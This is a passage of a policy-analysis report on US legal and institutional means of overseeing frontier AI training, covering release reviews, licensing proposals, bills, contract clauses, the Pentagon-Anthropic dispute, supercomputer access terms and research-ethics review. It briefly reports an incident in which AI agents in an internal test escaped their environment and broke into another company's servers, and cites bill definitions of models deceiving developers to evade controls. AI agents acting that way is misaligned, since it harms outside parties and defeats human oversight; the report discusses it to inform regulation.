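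The argument depends on what developers expect to happen if they refuse. OpenAI's agreement doesn't show what it expected, because it would have agreed whether it feared punishment or simply wanted to cooperate. Anthropic's experience is better evidence, since by Emil Michael's account the export controls were a direct response to its refusal. That dispute concerned a specific jailbreak in a product already on sale, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company merely for skipping a review. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later and would have been rash to ignore the precedent.

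The review also has several parts of a licensing regime. OpenAI submitted its plans, which served as an application, and government staff tested the model. An "is informed" letter could work like a revocation. But the review lacks a legal ban on unapproved release and a standard of proof. A company that releases its model without waiting breaks no known rule of the framework, which supports the administration's use of the word "voluntary". But unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a company that has done everything officials asked can't point to a published standard and demand an answer, and it has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

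"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what a leading American company faces when it wants to release a powerful closed model, at least while the threat of export controls remains credible. It doesn't fit the rest of the field, because the framework excludes open models, such as the one in the university run, and has no leverage over the foreign developer in the overseas run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

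More importantly for oversight of training, the review comes at the end of development. The order mentions models under development, but at the August briefing officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. By then, the company run would already have used its 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials could ask for better safeguards or a smaller launch, and the developer could do some more post-training, but it would be too late to prevent the run. The internal run might never be reviewed, because the company has no release to delay.

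### The case for a licence to train

The case for licensing training is that a model could cause serious harm before release. Someone could steal the weights from a data centre, or the model could act dangerously while the company is still testing it. If serious harm can't happen before release, a review at that point is enough, and an earlier licence would add burdens for little benefit.

The second danger became real in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's complaint cites an investigation by the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. A review before public release could have come too late to prevent it. But the agents did the damage when OpenAI ran them, not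 during pre-training, so the incident more clearly supports requiring permission for risky internal use than for starting pre-training.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a gradual route to licensing. Developers would first notify the government of large planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case like those nuclear operators prepare, giving a structured argument and evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they would need approval before training, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do, and regulators could also control release. Auditors would check data centres for secret runs, and a company that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

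A safety case written before training can show that the developer has protected its weights, tested smaller models, planned evaluations at particular checkpoints, and decided which results would make it stop. It can't show that the finished model will be harmless, because there is no model to test. Mark and Scher want companies to make the case for release before development begins, which would require evidence that doesn't exist yet. The nuclear construction permit is a better precedent. The applicant can leave questions open but must say how it will answer them before it operates the plant. An AI regulator could approve pre-training based on a security and testing plan, then require new evidence before the company gave the model tools or put it to use.

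### Objections to licensing

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually have the agency's successes in mind. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence from the company seeking approval. The drug caused severe birth defects in countries where it was sold, but American families were largely spared. Mark and Scher also like the repeated contact between companies and the regulator, which they think would reduce surprises after approval.

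Critics of drug approval rules say that officials get blamed for harmful drugs they approve but rarely for useful drugs they delay. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that stricter rules from 1962 had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without much benefit to patients. It is also harder to say what an AI company should have to prove than what a drug company should. A drug is a fixed compound for a particular disease, so a trial can measure whether patients recover, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses and its developer can change it the next month. A regulator could still require some proof by limiting the examination to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

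Another concern is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework, and smaller and open-source developers worry that such rules will entrench their larger rivals. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework's secrecy also helps those rivals.

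A high threshold would protect small developers from the cost of applying, since few can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The largest companies could still shape the standards, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier training. Such influence can go wrong, as it did in aviation when the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Publishing the rules and hiring independent experts would reduce the problem, though probably not remove it.

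The cost of delay is easier to estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, as assumed earlier, the 100,000 chips in the company run cost $4.8 million a day. The whole run costs about $830 million, and leaving the chips idle for a 30-day review would add $144 million, or 17%. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the run would cost the same but finish in twelve days. Leaving that site idle for 30 days would cost about $2.2 billion, more than twice as much as the training.

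These figures are close to the worst case. The developer could use the chips to serve customers while it waited, or apply during the two years it takes to build the data centre. It would be harder to get advance approval for changes that researchers decide on a week before the run. The FDA allows applicants to start human trials after 30 days unless it objects. A similar rule for training runs would prevent an understaffed office from stopping a run by accident, but it would also let a dangerous run proceed if the office was too busy to read the application.

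Belfield assumed in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year, which would be a manageable caseload for a regulator. He acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken his proposal. A regulator that lowered the 10^26 threshold enough to include most of the 2026 Claude models would receive many more applications and might have to examine university projects too. Licensing each company once, instead of licensing every run, would reduce the paperwork.

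The case for requiring a licence before pre-training is weaker than the case for requiring one before internal use. By the time of internal use, officials would have a model to test, and the company has already shown that accidents happen at that stage. But a developer that has spent $830 million on a training run will press hard for permission to use the model, which is a reason to settle the security and testing plan before the run starts.

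### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, which Modern Action, a site that explains bills, describes as mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over materials that could include code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They could not deploy a system without complying.

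The bill would require testing for a purely domestic project, which existing law does not. It would cover the company's training run even without a foreign employee, a defence contract or a broad reading of "export". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports a minimum fine of $1 million a day, far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 but only about a fifth of what the company's chips cost each day. However, the bill's ban applies to deployment, so a developer would not need permission to start training. LegisLetter lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

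The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on outside checks. Developers would face requirements that depend on their size, including risk-management frameworks and model cards, which are documents describing a model (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive registrations and incident reports and license the independent organisations that check developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill would therefore license these organisations rather than models or training runs.

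The FRONTIER Act's incident reports could cover earlier stages of development than a release review does. The definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a designed test and materially raises catastrophic risk. All of these can happen before release, including in the internal run, but officials would learn of them afterwards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and shows it before two House committees, with no action after its introduction on 23 July 2026.

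The Center for American Progress also cites the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress had introduced by August 2026, as an early attempt to address some of the problems of controlling frontier models. The think tank wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary presidential power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a power would give the government a firmer legal basis than it had for the June directive and let the developer challenge the decision. It could affect the company's training run before it ended only if it covered training as well as access to a finished model.

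## Conditions on government contracts and public computing

A government can bargain with companies that want its contracts or computers, as it can with tenants on federal land. It can refuse to buy a developer's model or provide time on a public supercomputer unless the developer accepts conditions on training.

### Contract clauses as a partial licence

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies that make federal purchasing economical and efficient. Courts generally uphold a policy if it has a "reasonably close nexus", or connection, to that purpose. Officials can write the policy into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts. It already requires refrigerator suppliers, for example, to report on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

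*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests a similar clause for AI. A contractor would have to follow set safety practices whenever it developed a frontier model, and could not publish a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. If every federal AI contract contained the clause, it would amount to a licensing requirement for any developer that wanted federal AI business, but it would not bind other companies.

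The survey calls the nexus test lenient and predicts that courts will uphold AI safety clauses. That prediction seems right for narrow clauses but optimistic for broad ones. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price limits. But when President Biden required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, three appeals courts upheld orders blocking the policy, while a fourth sided with him. A clause on the security of a model that an agency is buying is obviously connected to good purchasing, since a stolen or sabotaged model is a bad purchase. A clause that covers every model the company trains, including ones the government will never use, looks more like general regulation.

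The government can also enforce contract conditions through the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This would add to the government's capacity to detect violations, because an engineer who worked on a training run may know things that a contracting officer would probably not discover.

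### What federal AI contracts require now

Current contract terms mostly concern the government's data and the model's answers. White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule affects training, mainly post-training. Follow-up guidance in December 2025 lets agencies ask for information about pre-training and post-training, but the purpose is to judge neutrality.

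The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has written its own AI contract clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, so the definition depends on where a company trains its model, not how. The draft would also have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The June version dropped this licence and protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

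The law firm Venable says the June draft covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development (*GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, including the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

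The Pentagon has moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Congress has been more interested in security. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence policy law requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as tampering with training data and theft of model weights. This is the closest of these measures to a condition on safe training. It could protect checkpoints during a training run, but it doesn't require developers to look for dangerous abilities.

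These terms have to bind the company that trains the model, which often isn't the company that signs the contract. The Pentagon, for instance, got a version of Claude through Anthropic's partners. Many federal clauses solve this by requiring the main contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts, which lawyers call flowing them down. Without a flow-down clause, a software company could owe the government details of a training run when only its supplier has them.

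### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can act forcefully against a supplier but has directed little of that power at training. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance.

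In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with either the Defense Production Act or a supply-chain designation. Amodei publicly refused his terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth followed this with formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

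| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates it | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from work on national security systems | Bar contracts for information technology with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
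| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a hearing first. She also found that section 3252 concerns covert acts, not open disagreements about contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. The judge noted that the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

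The designation under section 4713 stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, the court rejected all of Anthropic's challenges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views, and that it had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

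The judges disagreed mainly about what "manipulate" means. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association, the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law was written for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

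Henderson's reading of Section 4713 seems better, because almost every software licence controls what the customer may do, and on the majority's reading any such term could make the company that wrote it a security risk. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" also comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that it covers similar conduct. The majority's reading has some support, since the section refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary", and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the section's verbs.

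The majority's view is the law for now. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### What the Pentagon did not ask about training

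The two disputed restrictions existed only as written terms. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, it could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Removing them would not have changed the model's parameters.

The government raised training later, when it had to justify the designation in court. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After the company produced evidence that it could not access a deployed model, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. To address that concern, the Pentagon could have asked to inspect the training data, review the post-training or see the records of who had changed the weights, but it did not. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before using it, and Judge Lin found nothing in the record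 to explain why those tests were not enough.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could discourage some safety measures. The court's evidence of risk included the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The California order describes one such case from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. The Pentagon has not objected to Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons, but a cautious developer could still conclude that a model with fewer built-in refusals is easier to sell to the government.

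Agencies could use section 4713 to make training safer. The section covers manipulation of a product's "design" and "production" by "any person". Design and production plausibly include training, and "any person" includes a spy who tampers with the data. An agency could therefore exclude a developer that left its training run open to sabotage, but only after finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. A security condition in the contract would usually be available, so the threat of exclusion is most useful for getting developers to comply with such a condition. The statute can't make a developer train safely if the developer is willing to lose the agency's business.

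### Whether a developer can decline the money

The usual objection to contract conditions is that a company can avoid them by giving up the contract. The direct sums are small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the annualized revenue of about $14 billion that the company reported in February 2026, and sales have grown since. The full $200 million would pay for less than a quarter of the company run. Anthropic also showed that a developer can refuse when it kept its two restrictions under a much heavier threat than the loss of one contract.

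The government can also put pressure on a developer through its customers. Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Losses of that size would be serious for most companies. More than a hundred business customers also contacted the company with concerns.

However, most of the threatened loss came from measures that the government could not defend, and the lawful exclusion was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work. The lawyers also said that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could use it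 as a tool to write software for a national security system.

The survey proposed in 2024 that contract conditions could forbid contractors from dealing with AI companies that ignored safety rules, and predicted that this would survive in court. The government's concession about Hegseth's ban makes that less certain, though a proper regulation under the Procurement Act would have a better legal basis than a social media post. Legislation would be safer. In 2018, Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar statute for AI would put pressure on every developer with large corporate customers, but it would be a new law rather than an extension of an existing one.

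A contract clause can affect a company's training run only if the developer sells to the government or its suppliers and wants to keep doing so. The clause can be in place before training starts, since a contract signed this year can cover a run that begins next year. A requirement to secure the weights of a model the government buys would be fairly safe in court. Conditions on a model trained for the developer's internal use would be harder to defend, because the government isn't buying that model and the conditions are less closely related to what it is buying. A foreign developer that sells nothing to US agencies has no contract to lose.

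### Terms for public supercomputers

Conditions have more force when a project can't go ahead without public machines. The university run needs 4.4 million chip-hours (4,096 chips for 45 days), which would cost about $9 million to rent commercially at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. That is a small expense for a frontier developer but a very large one for most university research groups.

The US Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Researchers apply for time, reviewers judge the scientific merit of each proposal, and the researchers' institution signs a user agreement. Those who intend to publish their results generally pay nothing, while companies that want to keep theirs secret pay the full cost. Oak Ridge National Laboratory forbids the use of its open-research computers to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The ban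 could rule out some training data, but it doesn't require a team to test whether an ordinary language model has learned something dangerous.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, connects the laboratories' computers and scientific data in a shared platform for AI research. The order requires the Energy Department to set cybersecurity standards for outside partners, vet the platform's users, and enforce rules on classified information and exports. These requirements protect the government's data and machines. By December 2025 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The department could add a safety test for models trained on the platform, and its nuclear security agency has people who could run one, having already helped Anthropic check what Claude knew about nuclear weapons. That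 agency later issued stop-work orders to Anthropic because of the president's directive, so excluding a company can also deprive the government of a chance to examine its models.

The National AI Research Resource offers researchers computing power, data and models from federal agencies and private donors. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024. Reviewers decide who gets access, so they could ask applicants for a safety plan along with the research plan. The pilot shares its capacity among many projects, most of them far smaller than the university run.

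A supercomputing centre that hosts the university run is better placed to oversee it than most regulators. Staff know about the project before training starts, and the centre's scheduling software records how many chips the team uses and for how long. Staff can use these records to calculate an upper bound on the run's FLOP. They could also release the computing time in stages, ask for test results on a checkpoint before each stage, and suspend the job if the team refused. These measures don't depend on a compute threshold, so the centre could apply them even though the run is below 10^25 FLOP.

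Such terms would probably hold up in court about as well as conditions on a federal lease, at least where they concern security or the purpose of the facility. The centre would still need experts to judge the test results. Its power over the model ends when the team copies the weights elsewhere, so the original agreement would have to include any requirement to test the model before publication. Which government can set the terms depends on who owns the centre. If an American state owns the machine, the state can write the terms, while the federal government would have to attach its conditions to any federal funding for the centre or the project.

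## Review of publicly funded research and university projects

American universities have boards that can stop experiments on people or require changes to plans to alter a virus, and funding agencies can refuse to fund a project. These reviews happen before the research starts, which is when a government would want to examine a training run. But each review covers a particular hazard or source of money, and training an ordinary language model usually falls under none of them.

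| Review | What triggers it | Who decides | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-subjects board | Federally supported or regulated research on living people or their private data | At least five members, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Permission to start or continue |
| Biosafety committee | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA at an institution that NIH funds for such work | At least five members, two of them outsiders | Approval of the experiment |
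| Dual-use review | Federally funded work that could make a biological agent more dangerous | An institutional panel, a federal review body and the funder | Federal money |
| Grant review | An application for a grant | Expert reviewers, agency staff and political appointees | The grant |

### Human-subjects boards

Many federal agencies share the Common Rule, a set of rules on research with people. The rules grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Department of Health and Human Services' version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve covered research before it begins. The board can demand changes, refuse approval, send an observer, and suspend a project that violates its requirements. If a board had these powers over AI training runs, it would in effect be licensing them.

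The rules apply only if researchers study a living person and either interact with that person or use identifiable private information. Pre-training on web text rarely meets this test, and the rules exempt the reuse of identifiable information that is already public. Developers often pay people to rate a model's answers during post-training, but the developers are studying the model, not the raters. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that boards like Stanford's don't count a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm.

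A trial that tests whether a model helps volunteers do laboratory tasks better would need a review board's approval, because the volunteers are research subjects. A team might therefore need permission to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, but not to train one that does.

Even if a board had authority over a training run, it could not weigh the most serious risks. Under the Common Rule, boards should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board could consider whether a model's disturbing answers might upset the people rating them, but not whether someone might use the finished model to plan an attack. Risks to bystanders are a difficult subject in other fields too, and SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, addressed them in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022).

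An agency could extend the work of institutional review boards (IRBs) to AI training without a new statute. Section 46.101(d) of the Common Rule lets the head of an agency require classes of research that it supports or regulates to comply with "some or all" of the rule, even if the rule doesn't otherwise cover them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) might use this provision to send large training projects to IRBs. It could leave out the ban on considering long-range effects, but the remaining standards mostly concern risks to human subjects, and a training run has no human subjects. NSF would have to write a new standard into its grant terms. A challenger could argue that a rule for protecting human subjects can't support a review that doesn't involve them.

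### Biosafety committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. Biologists had already voluntarily paused some experiments and met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Institutions must follow the guidelines as a condition of funding.

The NIH guidelines *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* have an unusually wide reach. An organisation that receives any NIH support for such research must apply them to all its projects of that kind, including those NIH doesn't fund. A biosafety committee checks these projects' procedures, staff and facilities. If the organisation breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its awards for such research, or require NIH approval for every such project there.

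NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy that would extend this system to laboratory research with a wide range of biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money. A committee could approve a project for up to three years and would have to publish its minutes. It would need NIH's permission before approving work with some new organisms. According to the comparison table in NIH (2026), one or a few members could approve certain low-risk experiments for the whole committee. NIH took comments until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the older guidelines still apply.

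Neither version covers a training run, because both concern physical material. The draft's definition of a novel organism does include organisms made by synthetic biology together with AI. A committee would review a plan to build such an organism, but not the model that designed it. However, the draft lets an institution give its committee duties outside the policy's scope, so a university could have its committee examine biological AI models.

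### Dual-use research after the 2024 policy

Some biological research is "dual-use", meaning its results could help people develop a vaccine or a weapon. The U.S. government issued a policy in 2024 that combined its earlier rules on this research, and universities prepared to start applying it on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

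The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. A project that might produce such a result can get federal money only after several checks:

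1. The lead researcher assesses the project and signs a statement about it.
2. A panel of at least five life scientists at the institution analyses the risks and benefits with the researcher, and they write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no such risk. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy instructs agencies to write their awards so that false assurances can lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

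Much of this system is new or unfinished. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, projects already identified as potentially dangerous were still on hold in September, pending NIH's own requirements.

The policy also has some effect on privately funded work. An institution that receives federal funding for life sciences research must screen all its research in that field and report any potentially dangerous projects that others fund. According to a footnote, stopping such research at all US institutions would require further legislation.

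### How the rules treat biological AI models

Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA sequences or protein structures and can propose new ones. The 2026 policy treats the computer work and the laboratory work differently.

| Project | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| A federally funded team trains a model on viral genomes and designs new viruses on a computer | Not prohibited |
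| The team plans to build one of the viruses, which might spread more easily than natural ones | Covered: the funder must refuse the project or send it for federal review |
| Part of the computer work takes place in a country of concern | No federal funding |
| A company with no federal life sciences money trains the model | Not bound, though the government encourages equivalent precautions |

The lead researcher of the team in the first row would apparently still have to assess the project and sign the statement, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But dangerous gain-of-function research is research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one, and a file of model weights is none of these. The policy also expressly does not prohibit purely computational work, even if researchers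 use it to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

The 2024 policy went slightly further on models, but only by encouraging institutions to assess computational research that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen, regardless of who funded it. The new policy replaces that advice with an interagency group to monitor AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose this over a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

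The government's firmer controls apply when a design is made into physical DNA. On 5 November 2026, the White House released a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers who check customers and their orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models.

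This choice is reasonable because a sequence can't infect anyone until somebody builds it, and many sequences designed by AI may not work even then. But the same report cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might not detect new dangerous sequences designed by AI. If screening can fail, it makes sense to check the most capable models as well.

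*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argued for compulsory checks on a small group of advanced biological models, and suggested training with more than 10^26 operations as one possible criterion. It gave three reasons why voluntary assessment would not be enough: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and nobody has agreed on a standard way to evaluate the risks. All three problems remain. But a threshold of 10^26 would exclude any biological model trained with only as much compute as the university run.

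A general-purpose language model is even further from the policy's scope. It may contain a lot of biological knowledge, but training it on ordinary text is not obviously life sciences research.

### Merit review and political review of grants

Grant review is easier to extend to AI because it also covers projects that don't involve a biological agent or a human subject. Expert reviewers judge whether a proposal is good science and worth the money. NSF also asks about a project's "broader impacts", its possible benefits to society. The agency could tell reviewers to mark down a large training project without a plan for security or testing. However, reviewers mostly compare proposals and rarely see a project again after the award.

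The Trump administration has been adding political review to this system. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule requiring senior political appointees to review all discretionary awards before agencies issue them, according to the University of Michigan. The rule would also give agencies more freedom to end awards. Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) objects that the rule "elevates political considerations over peer review". Rutgers University's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026) reports that the budget office had reviewed almost 165,000 comments on the proposal by early September.

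The rule was due to take effect in October, but section 157 of the stopgap funding law of 2 September bars the budget office from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December (BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension*). ASA, a trade association, expects Democrats to seek a permanent repeal and some Republicans to defend the rule (*Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). The grant-writing service Granted AI notes that section 157 leaves in place Executive Order 14332 and the reviews by political appointees that agencies had already set up under it.

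An appointee could use this power to oversee training without fitting a model into an old definition. The appointee could decline to fund a training run unless the university agreed to test the model's checkpoints, and a broad power to end awards might let the agency intervene partway through. However, few appointees could judge a training plan. The same discretion would let an appointee reject a safe project, such as a study of how models answer questions about elections, for political reasons. A published safety condition would be fairer to applicants and easier to defend in court.

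### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has shown how a funder can add a review of social risks without changing the Common Rule. In 2020 researchers there set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) with the university's institute for human-centred AI, which releases its research grants only after applicants have completed the review.

Applicants describe the main risks their project poses to society and explain how the research design will reduce them. After the usual merit review, a panel reads the proposals the institute wants to fund. One panel had faculty from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. The panel can ask for changes, suggest collaborators or raise new risks. In rare cases it may recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

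The panel examined 41 proposals in its first year. It went back to the applicants at least once on all large proposals and on 29% of the smaller seed grants. Its comments most often concerned harm to minority groups, the inclusion of different stakeholders, dual use, and whether data represented the population. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers. Of those who responded, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

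These answers are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because the researchers were judging their own projects and there was no comparison group. People who depend on the institute for grants may also hesitate to criticise its procedures, though the team had outsiders conduct the interviews.

The review has continued on a larger scale. The organisers drew on five years of experience to advise the federal funder in Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024). Stanford HAI reported that they had by then reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, for grants worth over $67 million. The average was about $420,000 per proposal, so most of the projects were probably far too small to train a model like the one in the university run.

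Microsoft's research division has run its own ethics review since 2013, and that review also considers effects on communities and societies. Companies can therefore adopt this kind of process, but no outside funder withholds money if they don't.

### China's ethics committees

China's general rules of 2023 require every organisation that does potentially problematic research to set up an ethics review committee, whoever funds the research. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the rules as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. Topics that need review include AI models capable of swaying public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own where people's lives may be at risk.

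The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. For activities on a high-risk list, outside experts then review it again. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the authorities also link ethics review to security assessments and to the filing of algorithms with the government.

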